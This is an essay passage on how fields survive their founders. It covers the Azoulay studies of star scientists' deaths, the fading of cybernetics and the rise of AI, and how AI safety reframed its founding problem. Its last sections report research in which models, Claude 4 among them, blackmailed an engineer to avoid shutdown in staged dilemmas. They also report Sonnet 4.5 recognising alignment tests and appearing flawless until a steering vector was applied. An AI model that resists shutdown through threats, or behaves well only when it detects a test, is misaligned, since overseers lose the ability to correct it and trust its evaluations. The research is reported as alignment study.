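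The economists then looked for similar subfields whose star had not died. For each starting paper, they searched the same journal and year for papers whose last author was another elite scientist, still living and within five years of the dead star's age. They kept papers with a similar number of authors and citations. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The papers related to each match formed a control subfield, which the economists assigned the dead star's date of death. This produced 31,142 control subfields.

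### The before-and-after comparison

As an invented example, suppose that people who never published with the star write 40 papers a year in a subfield before the star dies and 39 a year afterwards. In the matched subfield, whose star is still alive, the number falls from 40 to 36 over the same period. The first subfield would presumably have fallen to 36 as well if its star had lived. The actual number is 39/36 = 1.083 times the expected number, so the estimated effect of the death is a rise of 8.3%, even though the number of papers fell slightly.

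Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Azoulay and his colleagues applied it to all the subfields at once, adjusting for the calendar year and the age of each subfield. Their model multiplies the expected number of papers after a death by eᵇ, where b is the coefficient it estimates. In the invented example, b is the natural logarithm of 39/36, or about 0.08, which corresponds to an increase of e^0.08 − 1, or about 8%.

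In the real data, as in the example, activity declined in both groups of subfields, but more slowly where the star had died. Activity in both groups had peaked about two years before the death. A "rise" in these results therefore means more papers than in the matched subfields, not necessarily more than before.

The method also requires the two groups to have followed similar paths until the death, and they did. Deaths after a long illness are slightly less reliable evidence, because a star with time to prepare might choose and promote successors. About half of the 452 stars died this way, and 185 died suddenly. The main results held for both kinds of death when analyzed separately.

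### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from outsiders

After a death, papers by anyone who had ever published with the star fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, not counting the star's own papers. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (a coefficient of 0.082), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 15%. Both effects grew over time. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the 8.6% rise in other scientists' output outweighed the 20.7% fall in collaborators' output. Together, these changes give a net rise of about 5.4%. The economists' direct estimate was 5.2%, though it was too imprecise to rule out no change.

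The additional papers were unusually successful. The economists ranked papers by their eventual citations against others from the same year, and the coefficients convert into these changes in papers by non-collaborators:

| Citation rank | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| Top 25%, below the top 5% | +13.3% |
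| Top 5%, below the top 1% | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The first three changes are indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the growth was in papers that other scientists went on to use.

Most of these papers came from scientists who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers were not necessarily young. They worked on the subfield's central questions and tended to draw on more recent research, but the growth came from papers that cited nothing published within the subfield. The newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's accepted views. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay said in the American Economic Association's summary, *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

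The effect was also modest. When the economists repeated the analysis with plain counts, they found that the average subfield gained 0.41 papers a year, on top of about 3.3. The newcomers' papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, so these subfields changed direction but the newcomers did not publish more overall.

### What the co-authors lost

An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010), examined how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their co-authors rather than their fields. According to the working-paper version (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), the scientists had 5,267 co-authors on medical school faculties. After a scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with papers in widely cited journals given more weight. The fall became clear after three or four years, and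 their output never recovered.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. Those whose own work was closest to the star's in subject suffered most. Interrupted projects can't explain much of the effect on co-authors, because on average they had last published with the star nine years earlier. The loss of a powerful friend doesn't seem to explain it either. Co-authors fared no worse if the star had connections to NIH review panels, and former trainees fared no worse than other co-authors.

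Together, the two studies suggest that some collaborators moved to other subjects. Collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the star's subfields, while co-authors' total output fell by less than a tenth. The samples and measures differ, so this is only a plausible reading.

### How the results changed before publication

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) first circulated their findings in a working paper with the same title as the 2019 article, and many people encountered the results there. The working paper's estimate of the rise in papers by non-collaborators, 8.0%, was almost the same as the published one, but several other findings changed between the two versions.

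| | 2015 working paper | 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators' papers | Down "on the order of 40%" | Down 20.7% |
| All papers | Up about 2%, imprecise | Up 5.2%, imprecise |
| Newcomers' work elsewhere | No sign of a fall | Fell enough to offset their new papers |
| Barriers to newcomers | Large effects | Tentative effects |

The 40% figure was wrong even by the working paper's own estimate. The coefficient was −0.412, which means a fall of about 34% (e^−0.412 − 1 = −0.338). Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage works for 0.08 but not for 0.412. Much of the fall was automatic, because the 2015 count included the star's own papers, which stopped when the star died. Without them, the fall was 20.4%. PBS NewsHour had already reported the 40% figure in *Does science advance one funeral at a time, researchers ask* (2016).

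In 2015 the economists also thought their results strengthened the case for capping the money one laboratory could receive and for reviewing papers without knowing who wrote them. They dropped this advice from the published article. In a 2018 revision, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long" but were probably not bad for science on balance.

Some later papers that build on the result do not test it independently. For example, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the same matched subfields to study a different question, and includes the star's death only as a control variable. An independent test would need to study another discipline, or at least define subfields differently.

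### Barriers that outlasted the star

Few of the stars were in a position to block newcomers by rejecting their papers or grant applications. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and only three edited journals. Newcomers seem to have stayed away because an eminent person was already working in the field. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13.3% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with 3.7% after the death of a less-cited star.

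Some subfields remained hard to enter even then. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the more-cited stars and divided their subfields at the median for several possible barriers:

| Possible barrier | How they measured it | Rise where it was weaker | Rise where it was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the approach | Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Agreement on the approach | Share of references to papers within the subfield | 17.5% | 10.1% |
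| Tight collaboration | How often two co-authors of the same person had also published together | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Collaborators' control of journals | Editorials the star's collaborators wrote | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Collaborators' control of grants | Collaborators on NIH panels | 14.3% | A fall of 7.5% |
| Collaborators' control of grants | Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH money | 19.0% | 8.8% |

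All six comparisons point the same way, which is the best reason to take them seriously, because each is weak on its own. The differences for agreement and tight collaboration were not statistically significant, and the 7.5% fall comes from a small group of subfields and could easily be due to chance. The comparisons also show only correlations, since nobody assigned subfields to be tightly knit. A subfield with one accepted method might attract few newcomers because its main questions have been answered.

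Agreement is the most interesting barrier to newcomers because scientists usually count it as a sign of success. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), which cites the 2019 findings, argues that researchers who share methods and data will confirm one another's results more often and grow more confident, whether or not a different approach would produce the same results. If so, newcomers may be least likely to enter the subfields that most need them.

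### Fields without journals, posts or public grants

Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their findings to disciplines where people work together differently. Young fields differ even more from the ones they studied. When Herskowitz died, journals kept publishing yeast biology, universities kept paying yeast biologists, and the NIH kept accepting applications. A newcomer who wanted to take up his questions needed no one's permission and already had a salary. The BCL, by contrast, had little except grants von Foerster won himself.

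The mix of people is also different. In the medical subfields, people who had not collaborated with the star were already writing about 89% of the papers. In a new field, most of the active people may have worked with the founder. If collaborators write 80% of a young field's papers, and each group's output changes by the same percentage as in medicine, the field's total output falls by about 15%, whereas the medical subfields grew. Output would stay level if collaborators wrote about 29% of the papers. These estimates are optimistic for a young field because they assume that outsiders can enter as easily as they could in medicine.

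The worst case is a group with no common employer, journal or subject. In June 2015, a few days after the physicist Eshel Ben-Jacob died, researchers in microbiology, linguistics, economics, cancer biology and other subjects met at Tel Aviv University to discuss how to stay together. All of them knew Ben-Jacob, but many knew only a few of the others. A colleague who was there recalls in *Eshel Ben-Jacob* (2018) that he expected the group to fragment, since only Ben-Jacob could have assembled it. He was forecasting as a grieving friend, and he does not report what happened next. But the group had the same structure as von Foerster's laboratory, and outsiders have no obvious reason to join such a group once the person at its center is gone.

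In a field without institutions, a founder's death would probably reduce colleagues' output, as it does in medicine, but newcomers would not make up for the loss. By one measure, cybernetics should have been easy to enter, because its members never agreed on an approach. But a lack of agreement helps newcomers only if the field still has institutions, such as journals that will publish their work or departments that will hire them.

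AI safety now looks more like the life sciences in that it has salaried jobs in companies, universities and government. Its grants are less like the NIH's, because much of the money comes from a few donors with ties to the early community. This resembles the subfields that grew least after a star scientist died, where the star's collaborators controlled the grants.

Keeping a founder's agenda going can also conflict with renewing the field. The usual way to deal with succession risk is to train close colleagues and leave them in charge of jobs and funding, but fewer newcomers arrived under those conditions. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that such gatekeeping might be useful when a field is just beginning, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's work. They could not test this because their data come from mature subfields.

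### Founders who are still alive

Most founders in this history stopped leading before they died. MIRI's announcement gave other people evidence about whether the research was promising, which a scientist's heart attack does not. The 2019 results are therefore no reason to expect many newcomers to enter a field after its founder turns pessimistic.

A living founder can also keep an audience and answer critics. If eminence alone kept life scientists out of a subfield, a founder who has stopped contributing may still discourage newcomers, so colleagues lose a source of ideas and nobody replaces it. Wiener may have had this effect after his break with McCulloch, though nobody knows whether his fame discouraged anyone from working on the brain. But a living founder can also endorse a new approach or come back, as Christiano did at ARC.

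Even with 452 deaths and thousands of matched subfields, the 2019 study could only narrow the rise to between 3% and 15%. A historian of cybernetics or AI safety has perhaps a dozen departures to compare, few of them deaths and none with a close match. An effect of 8% would be too small to detect among so few cases, and only something like the collapse of a whole laboratory would stand out.

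## How later cyberneticians changed the problem they inherited

Cybernetics had few departments or degree courses, so its famous name was one of the main things its founders left to their successors. Some successors kept the name but changed its meaning. Others continued much of the founders' work, such as automatic control and machines that learn, under other names.

### Mead's challenge

The change within the field still called cybernetics began with a talk Margaret Mead gave at the American Society for Cybernetics' first conference. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, traces the talk to 1967, though writers often date it to 1968, when it appeared in print. Mead described a meeting in Atlanta in 1955, where people were founding a society for general systems theory, a related attempt to find principles common to all complex systems. She had suggested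 that they use their theory to work out what size and kind of society they needed, and they laughed at her.

She then made the same suggestion to the cyberneticians. In the passage that the American Society for Cybernetics reprints, she asked how many members they wanted, from which groups, and how they would keep from "getting steadily older" until young people no longer wanted to join because they couldn't talk to the members. She said that perhaps they should plan for the society to end in ten years, with the option of extending the date. The society's members had these questions about succession in writing from the start.

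Mead had not given her talk a title. Von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings, could not reach her during her fieldwork, so he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". Sweeting considers Mead's proposal broader and more practical than the work on individual observers that von Foerster later published under the same title. Von Foerster changed the problem from how to run a society to how people know anything.

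### A therapist inside the system

Von Foerster distinguished first-order from second-order cybernetics at the society's 1974 meeting in Philadelphia. First-order cybernetics studies the systems being observed, while second-order cybernetics studies the people or systems that observe. He also gave a version by Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built teaching machines, in which a first-order observer states the system's purpose and a second-order observer states his or her own.

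Family therapy shows the difference. *A Cybernetic Approach to Family Therapy* gives a first-order account, treating the family as an organism with built-in regulation that the therapist tries to alter. Suppose two parents quarrel, their teenage son skips school, and they stop quarrelling to deal with him. Once he goes back to school, they start again. A therapist could draw this as a feedback loop, notice that the truancy stops the quarrelling, and help the parents find another way to end a quarrel.

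But the therapist also affects the family. Suppose she counts the quarrels each week and holds a session only after a week with four or more. A session halves the next week's number, and without a session the number doubles. Starting from four, the weekly counts go 4, 2, 4, 2 for as long as she keeps to her rule. A colleague who saw only the counts might think the family had a natural two-week cycle, when the therapist's rule produces it. If she held a session every week, the counts would go 4, 2, 1.

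A control engineer could handle this by drawing a larger loop that includes the therapist, but that would still be first-order cybernetics, and von Foerster wanted more. The therapist has decided what counts as a quarrel and that quarrels matter more than, for example, the father's drinking. Those decisions reflect her own purposes, and whoever draws the larger loop has made similar decisions. A second-order therapist would examine her decisions and tell the family what she was trying to achieve.

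In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, the printed version of his talk, von Foerster (1979) used obscenity as an example. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. He then rejected the ideal of objectivity, which he defined as keeping the observer's properties out of the description. He argued that the ideal was nonsense because nobody could describe anything without having the properties that made describing possible.

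This does not follow. Someone has to measure the painting to find its width, but people with very different opinions of it will get the same width. Von Foerster is more convincing about judgements that vary with the person making them, and therapists make many of those. He also had a moral reason for his view. He warned that people who do not state their own purposes will have purposes chosen for them, and will then excuse themselves by saying they were obeying orders.

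### How new was it?

Scott, who worked with Pask, writes in his history *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004) that the distinction was already implicit in the early cyberneticians' thinking. This view has some support, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined purposeful behaviour by how an observer may interpret it. But they mentioned the observer only in passing before discussing examples such as torpedoes and cats, whereas von Foerster made the observer the main subject.

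Scott also suggests that without von Foerster's leadership there might have been no conversation theory (Pask's account of learning) and no theory of autopoiesis (Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that living things continually produce themselves). That would be a large founder effect, but it is doubtful in Pask's case, because von Foerster took Pask's version of the distinction from a 1969 paper by Pask. Von Foerster's hospitality at the BCL, where visitors met one another, probably mattered more than his being first with an idea.

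The people involved also did not agree on a definition. Umpleby lists several, including Varela's contrast between controlled and autonomous systems. A therapist could examine her own motives, as Pask wanted, without taking a view on whether families are autonomous in Varela's sense.

The circle was small, and parts of it depended on one person. Oliver Wells, a retired businessman, owned and edited *Artorga*, a newsletter that circulated early papers by von Foerster and Maturana to several hundred subscribers. One of Wells's last acts was to call the "First International Conference on Self-Referential Systems", which Scott attended. So few people came that they held it in Wells's hotel suite. The newsletter stopped when he died in the early 1970s.

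Second-order ideas were most welcome among people who worked largely through conversation. Von Foerster's contacts in Palo Alto helped spread them through family therapy, and the psychotherapist Mony Elkaïm later wrote in *Kybernetes* (volume 34, issue 3/4) about what he owed to von Foerster. Sociologists took them up through Niklas Luhmann, who put the observer at the centre of his theory of social systems. Critics have been scathing. Auerbach, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls Maturana's theory "flaky metaphysics".

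### The society loses its journal and most of its members

The American Society for Cybernetics began in 1964 with people who had little in common with family therapists. Umpleby names six members of the Washington lunch club that founded it, including employees of the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM, the computer maker Univac and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Auerbach writes that the CIA created the society, but he may be overstating the agency's part, since Umpleby lists only one CIA employee. Both men trace the society to fear of a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union.

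A grant from the National Science Foundation helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In the early 1970s the society's officers fell out with the publisher, which won the dispute in arbitration. The journal continued without the society and published mainly engineering, while cyberneticians were turning towards biology and the social sciences. The society had lost its most visible link with engineers as the two groups' interests were separating.

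Then the officers in Washington quarrelled, and a rival American Cybernetics Association formed in Philadelphia. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, about ten years after Mead had suggested planning for its end. The two organisations reunited a few years later, keeping the older one's name and the newer one's by-laws. Umpleby, who became president, helped restart the conferences and restore relations with the journal, but the society usually had fewer than 400 members.

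At a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, the society's members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, hoping to bring about a scientific revolution. Membership then fell to about 100, a loss of about three-quarters if it had been close to 400. Umpleby attributes the decline to the decision, but his figures are rough, and he does not record how quickly people left or what reasons they gave. His explanation is still plausible, because engineers who lost interest could join one of the large engineering societies instead.

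Von Foerster had retired more than a decade earlier, so his followers chose this course without needing him to run the society. His framing had outlasted his laboratory, but it was too narrow to keep most of the people who had joined under the older framing. The American figures understate how many people followed it, since interest was stronger in Europe. By the early 1990s, some members had tired of revolution and wanted to do ordinary research.

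### John McCarthy's new name

The most successful departure from the name "cybernetics" came much earlier, while Wiener, McCulloch and von Neumann were all alive. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and several colleagues proposed a summer study of "artificial intelligence". Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* quotes their plan for ten people to spend two months on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

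Decades later, McCarthy gave two accounts of the name. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he recalled editing a collection of papers with Shannon. They called it *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast".

McCarthy gave his other account in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the term "artificial intelligence" was invented partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

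Azoulay and colleagues inferred that newcomers avoid a subfield because an eminent person is already there. McCarthy's remark is rare first-hand evidence of that motive, though he responded by starting a field with another name. Wiener could also put people off more directly. In 1954 he wrote to Herbert Simon, an economist who later became one of the founders of AI, and to a colleague of Simon's, bluntly dismissing their work.

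McCarthy also objected on technical grounds. He thought the way to machine intelligence was to program digital computers, and Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. Ashby's Homeostat, for example, was a purpose-built electrical device with no program. Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching through possible sequences of steps. If ten steps are possible at each stage, a six-step proof is one of a million sequences. A rule of thumb that leaves only three steps worth trying at each stage reduces the million to 729.

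The AI researchers kept only part of the original problem. They wanted machines that could do what intelligent people do, and most cared less than Wiener had about whether animals worked the same way. The earlier cyberneticians' influence varied even among the organisers. Marvin Minsky told McCarthy that Wiener and von Neumann had not influenced him, but he acknowledged McCulloch's influence.

### How a poor summer became a field

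The Dartmouth project achieved little. McCarthy's group asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500, but the money came through in December, when most people had already made summer plans. Participants came for short periods that did not all overlap, did no real joint work and wrote no report. McCarthy nevertheless thought the name "artificial intelligence" had helped. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, Jerome Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled.

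AI then gained institutional support that cybernetics had lacked. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres for AI research and graduate teaching. They were also among the first 11 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Newell and Simon helped set up a computer science department in 1965, and Stanford, where McCarthy worked, opened one the same year. A student could now take a doctorate in AI and get a job teaching it, which would have been much harder in cybernetics.

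The leaders of AI used this position to set the field's boundaries, and they left out some topics that AI had inherited from cybernetics. Researchers cited work on neural networks more than symbolic work in the 1950s and early 1960s, but much less in the 1970s and 1980s. Scott calls the dominance of symbolic AI pernicious because it deprived other research of funding.

McCarthy's recollections complicate that charge. He credited AI's early funding largely to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who persuaded the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency to create a budget for computing and then ran it. This was new money, and von Foerster still had seven grants in 1968. Licklider had also attended the Macy conferences, so the most important patron of AI, the rival field, came from the old cybernetic circle. Scott may be right about later years, when money was scarcer.

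### Control engineers and complexity researchers

According to Stephan's review of Kline's history, *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, control engineers applied increasingly sophisticated theories of feedback to more complex systems but largely stopped calling this cybernetics after the 1950s. They didn't need the word because electrical engineering departments were already teaching the mathematics without it. However, the professional society for systems engineering kept "Cybernetics" in its name.

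The break was sharper in complexity research, the study of how large-scale order arises from many simple interactions. Umpleby regards the early 1960s conferences on self-organising systems as forerunners of this work, yet he complained in 2008 that writers at the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known centre, rarely referred to cybernetics. He blames the lack of university programmes in cybernetics, because people tend to reinvent ideas that they were never taught.

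The institute's press has since published an anthology, *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. Mitchell's chapter in it, *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, introduces a paper by Minsky on the prospects for AI, so at least one Santa Fe researcher has placed cybernetics in the field's history. One chapter doesn't disprove Umpleby's complaint about the ordinary literature, though he gives no citation count to support it.

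### Kline's explanation

According to Auerbach's summary of Kline's account, cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and a younger generation with less sympathy for it took over, not because of a deliberate turn against it. The dates fit loosely, since four of the best-known founders died between 1957 and 1969, and the field was fading by the end of the 1960s.

However, much of the younger generation had lost interest before the founders died. McCarthy picked another name in 1955, and many engineers had stopped using "cybernetics" before Wiener's death. According to Stephan's summary of the same book, many people thought the word overused by 1964, and attempts to apply cybernetics in biology and sociology had often disappointed. The founders' deaths can't explain this earlier loss of interest, but they may explain why nobody with comparable standing was left to win the next generation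 back.

Cybernetics differed from the life sciences, where outsiders moved into a subfield after its star scientist died. Many of the likely newcomers to cybernetics had already left for other fields, where they had jobs, students and prizes, so they had little reason to return after Wiener died.

### Did cybernetics succeed by dissolving?

The designers Dubberly and Pangaro take a more positive view in an essay for an exhibition catalogue. They agree that cybernetics peaked around 1970 and then crashed. But they describe it as now "at once everywhere and nowhere", and they attribute its lack of a home partly to its success, because many other fields had absorbed its ideas.

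Some of this absorption can be traced from person to person. In his 1964 book on design, the architect Christopher Alexander drew repeatedly on Ashby's account of adaptation. Alexander argued that a good building fits its surroundings and the people in it, and that its parts fit one another. Charles Owen, who taught design in Chicago, obtained Alexander's computer programs on punched cards and based a course on Alexander's work. The course ran for more than thirty years, and its students used a version of Ashby's ideas whether or not they had heard of him.

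The statistician Cosma Shalizi was more sceptical in his notebook entry *Cybernetics*, drafted in the 1990s. He agreed that the science had dissolved into others. His example was a book on how nerve cells carry information, which would once have been a masterwork of biological cybernetics but is now simply good neuroscience. But he counted only about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of mathematics in cybernetics. He argued that control works so differently in animals, machines and societies that they share only very general features, such as the need for feedback and a channel to carry information, and that everyone who needed those ideas had them by then.

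In 2021 Shalizi decided that this last point had been too optimistic. Some people evidently did not know that feedback has to reach someone able to act on it, even though they needed to. That is a problem for the idea of success by dispersal, since a dissolved field has nobody whose job is to teach its basic lessons to the next group that needs them.

Reinvention is also a difficulty. If complexity researchers worked out self-organisation for themselves, the idea was a good one, but cybernetics can hardly take credit for passing it on. Mead and her colleagues had also wanted a common language for the disciplines, not only useful ideas in each. By that standard, the dispersal of cybernetics was a failure, though engineers and designers got a good deal out of it.

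Kline's explanation is compatible with Dubberly and Pangaro's dispersal view, because he mainly explains what happened to a group of people and a word, while they trace ideas. Neither explanation gives enough weight to the lack of departments and degree courses, which could have trained successors to the founders and kept the ideas together.

### Revivals of the ideas and the name

AI has since moved back towards the part of cybernetics that AI's founders left out. *Conjoined Twins* points out that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks, and Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, in *Neurons spike back*, describe the change as a revival of the adaptive machines of the cybernetic era. Auerbach goes further and says the cyberneticians "got the philosophy right" by modelling minds as creatures with bodies in an environment. His example, a program that plays Go, is an odd choice because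 the program has no body and its environment is only a board with fixed rules. Neural networks also run as programs on digital computers, so McCarthy was right about the machinery even if he and his colleagues backed the wrong method.

People have revived the old name too, on a much smaller scale. Ranulph Glanville, president of the American Society for Cybernetics from 2009 to 2014, took Mead's talk as an instruction to cyberneticians to practise what they preached. From 2010 the society replaced conventional conferences with conversations that could change direction as questions came up. Sweeting found this frustrating and exciting. Pangaro became president in 2021 and, with Kate Doyle and others, began #NewMacy, a project that is named after the original conferences and addresses large social problems. Pangaro had complained that cyberneticians talked too much among themselves, and wanted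 them to pick a problem and act on it.

Umpleby has continued to argue, in *Second-Order Cybernetics as a Fundamental Revolution in Science*, that including scientists in the system they describe gives the social sciences a new foundation. Few social scientists appear to have rebuilt their fields on it, although the International Sociological Association has a research committee on sociocybernetics.

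These revivals have depended heavily on personal teaching. Glanville came to cybernetics as a young architecture student. His mentors included Pask and von Foerster, and he later helped supervise Sweeting's doctorate. Sweeting's study of Mead's talk was a lecture in Glanville's memory.

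## How later AI safety researchers changed the problem they inherited

Many researchers who might have continued cybernetics went into fields with other names. AI safety has kept its name, and most people in it still share the founders' fear that an advanced AI will act against human interests. Later researchers have changed the work more than they have changed this fear, as shown by their answers to the question of how an AI could come to have good values.

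### From friendly AI to prosaic alignment

Yudkowsky thought that designers had to give an AI its values before it began to improve itself. A list of good things would not work, because people disagree about what is good and often change their minds. In 2004 he proposed a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

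Nobody knew how to turn this into a program. Progress would have meant a design and a convincing argument that the AI would have the right goal and keep it through every change it made to itself. Good behaviour by a weak AI was poor evidence, because the designers would have only one chance with a strong one. Agent foundations research kept much the same standard.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents with machine learning systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up instead of cleaning it. It might also need to know whether to throw away stray objects, but its owner might not want to be asked every time.

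In this version, designers supply the reward that determines the robot's values, but the reward is incomplete or takes too many resources to give often enough. Researchers can show progress with an experiment that tests whether a simulated robot breaks the vase. Someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky could run it. But this version leaves out the largest part of his question, which was what goals a very powerful AI should have.

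Christiano still worked on the problem of powerful AI, but he made different assumptions about how people would build it. Under prosaic alignment, researchers assume that advanced AI will come from methods like today's machine learning, so they can start work on those methods now. In 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. If the operator prefers oranges but the AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, the AI is mistaken but still aligned by this definition.

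This definition leaves the choice of values to the operator, so an AI that loyally served a criminal would be aligned with the criminal. It also changes the evidence researchers need. They have to show that a training method still works when the AI knows more than its supervisors, and that companies can afford to use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback meets the second condition but not obviously the first, because people can reward only what looks good to them.

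Outsiders did not impose these changes. Christiano and Olah both belong to Ngo's "old guard".

### How Anthropic teaches values

AI companies now have to decide in practice how their models should act. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team works to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless" and to develop an ideal persona for its AI model, Claude. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why.

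Researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude did this mostly because of a gap in its training, rather than because some part of the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas it was acting on its own with tools such as email.

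A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and developers then train it to behave as a particular assistant. When the later training doesn't cover a situation, the model seems to fall back on the earlier text, which includes many stories about treacherous AIs. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The founders' warnings are presumably in the text too, though Kutasov and colleagues mention only science fiction.

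The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this worked badly. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
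|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To get the better reasoning, the researchers told the model to think carefully about rules and honesty while it wrote the examples, then removed this instruction before training. The advice in the last row is more surprising, because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it, without using tools. Most of the effect came from having Claude compare each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less often than with no added training.

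Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one set of experiments, a large enough collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting reasonable limits. The researchers' theory was that a model that has learned about people from human writing will generalise somewhat like a healthy person. They admit that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

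Anthropic's approach to training Claude is closer to Yudkowsky's question than the cleaning robot example was. Anthropic wants Claude to obey and also to have good reasons for what it does, but it gives Claude those reasons in prose and examples rather than in a formal goal. Progress means that Claude misbehaves less in situations unlike those it was trained on.

By that standard, the record is mixed. After training on staged dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow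 contexts.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first trained each on documents about a different statement of the values it should have. The models ended up with different values. As the founders had feared, the same good actions are compatible with many motives, and here the earlier documents influenced which motive each model learned. Li and colleagues offer this earlier training as a tool, and it did substantially reduce misbehaviour. The result also means that a developer who looks only at the examples of good behaviour cannot tell which values a model has learned.

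### When the model recognises the test

All of these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, but the model had become much better at recognising such tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and his team, explains how Lindsey's group at Anthropic worked around this problem.

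A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers gave the model two prompts, one that looked like a test and one that looked like real use, and subtracted the second resulting state from the first. This difference is called a steering vector. In a much simplified example, the state has only two numbers and is (3, 8) for the test and (3, 2) for real use, so the steering vector is (0, 6). If the model is later in the state (5, 7), subtracting the vector gives (5, 1), which weakens the model's representation of being tested and leaves the other number unchanged.

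Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time with the vector subtracted. The figure is uncertain because interfering with a model's state can have side effects, and DeepMind's team considers ruling them out a core difficulty. Even so, the 0% is hard to accept as a measure of the model's values. The 0% may also be partly due to the staged dilemmas in Sonnet 4.5's training, since a model trained on thousands of them has had a lot of practice at spotting one.

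evhub, the forum name of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, wrote in November 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He compared Claude 3 Opus with a median person by asking whose coherent extrapolated volition he would choose, and thought he would probably choose Claude's. Yudkowsky's measure had thus survived for 21 years, although Hubinger was applying it to a machine whose values came from training on text. He remained very worried about future models.

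In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. His plan begins by getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. Researchers can't safely test whether an AI would take over when it could, so they have to infer its behaviour on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones.

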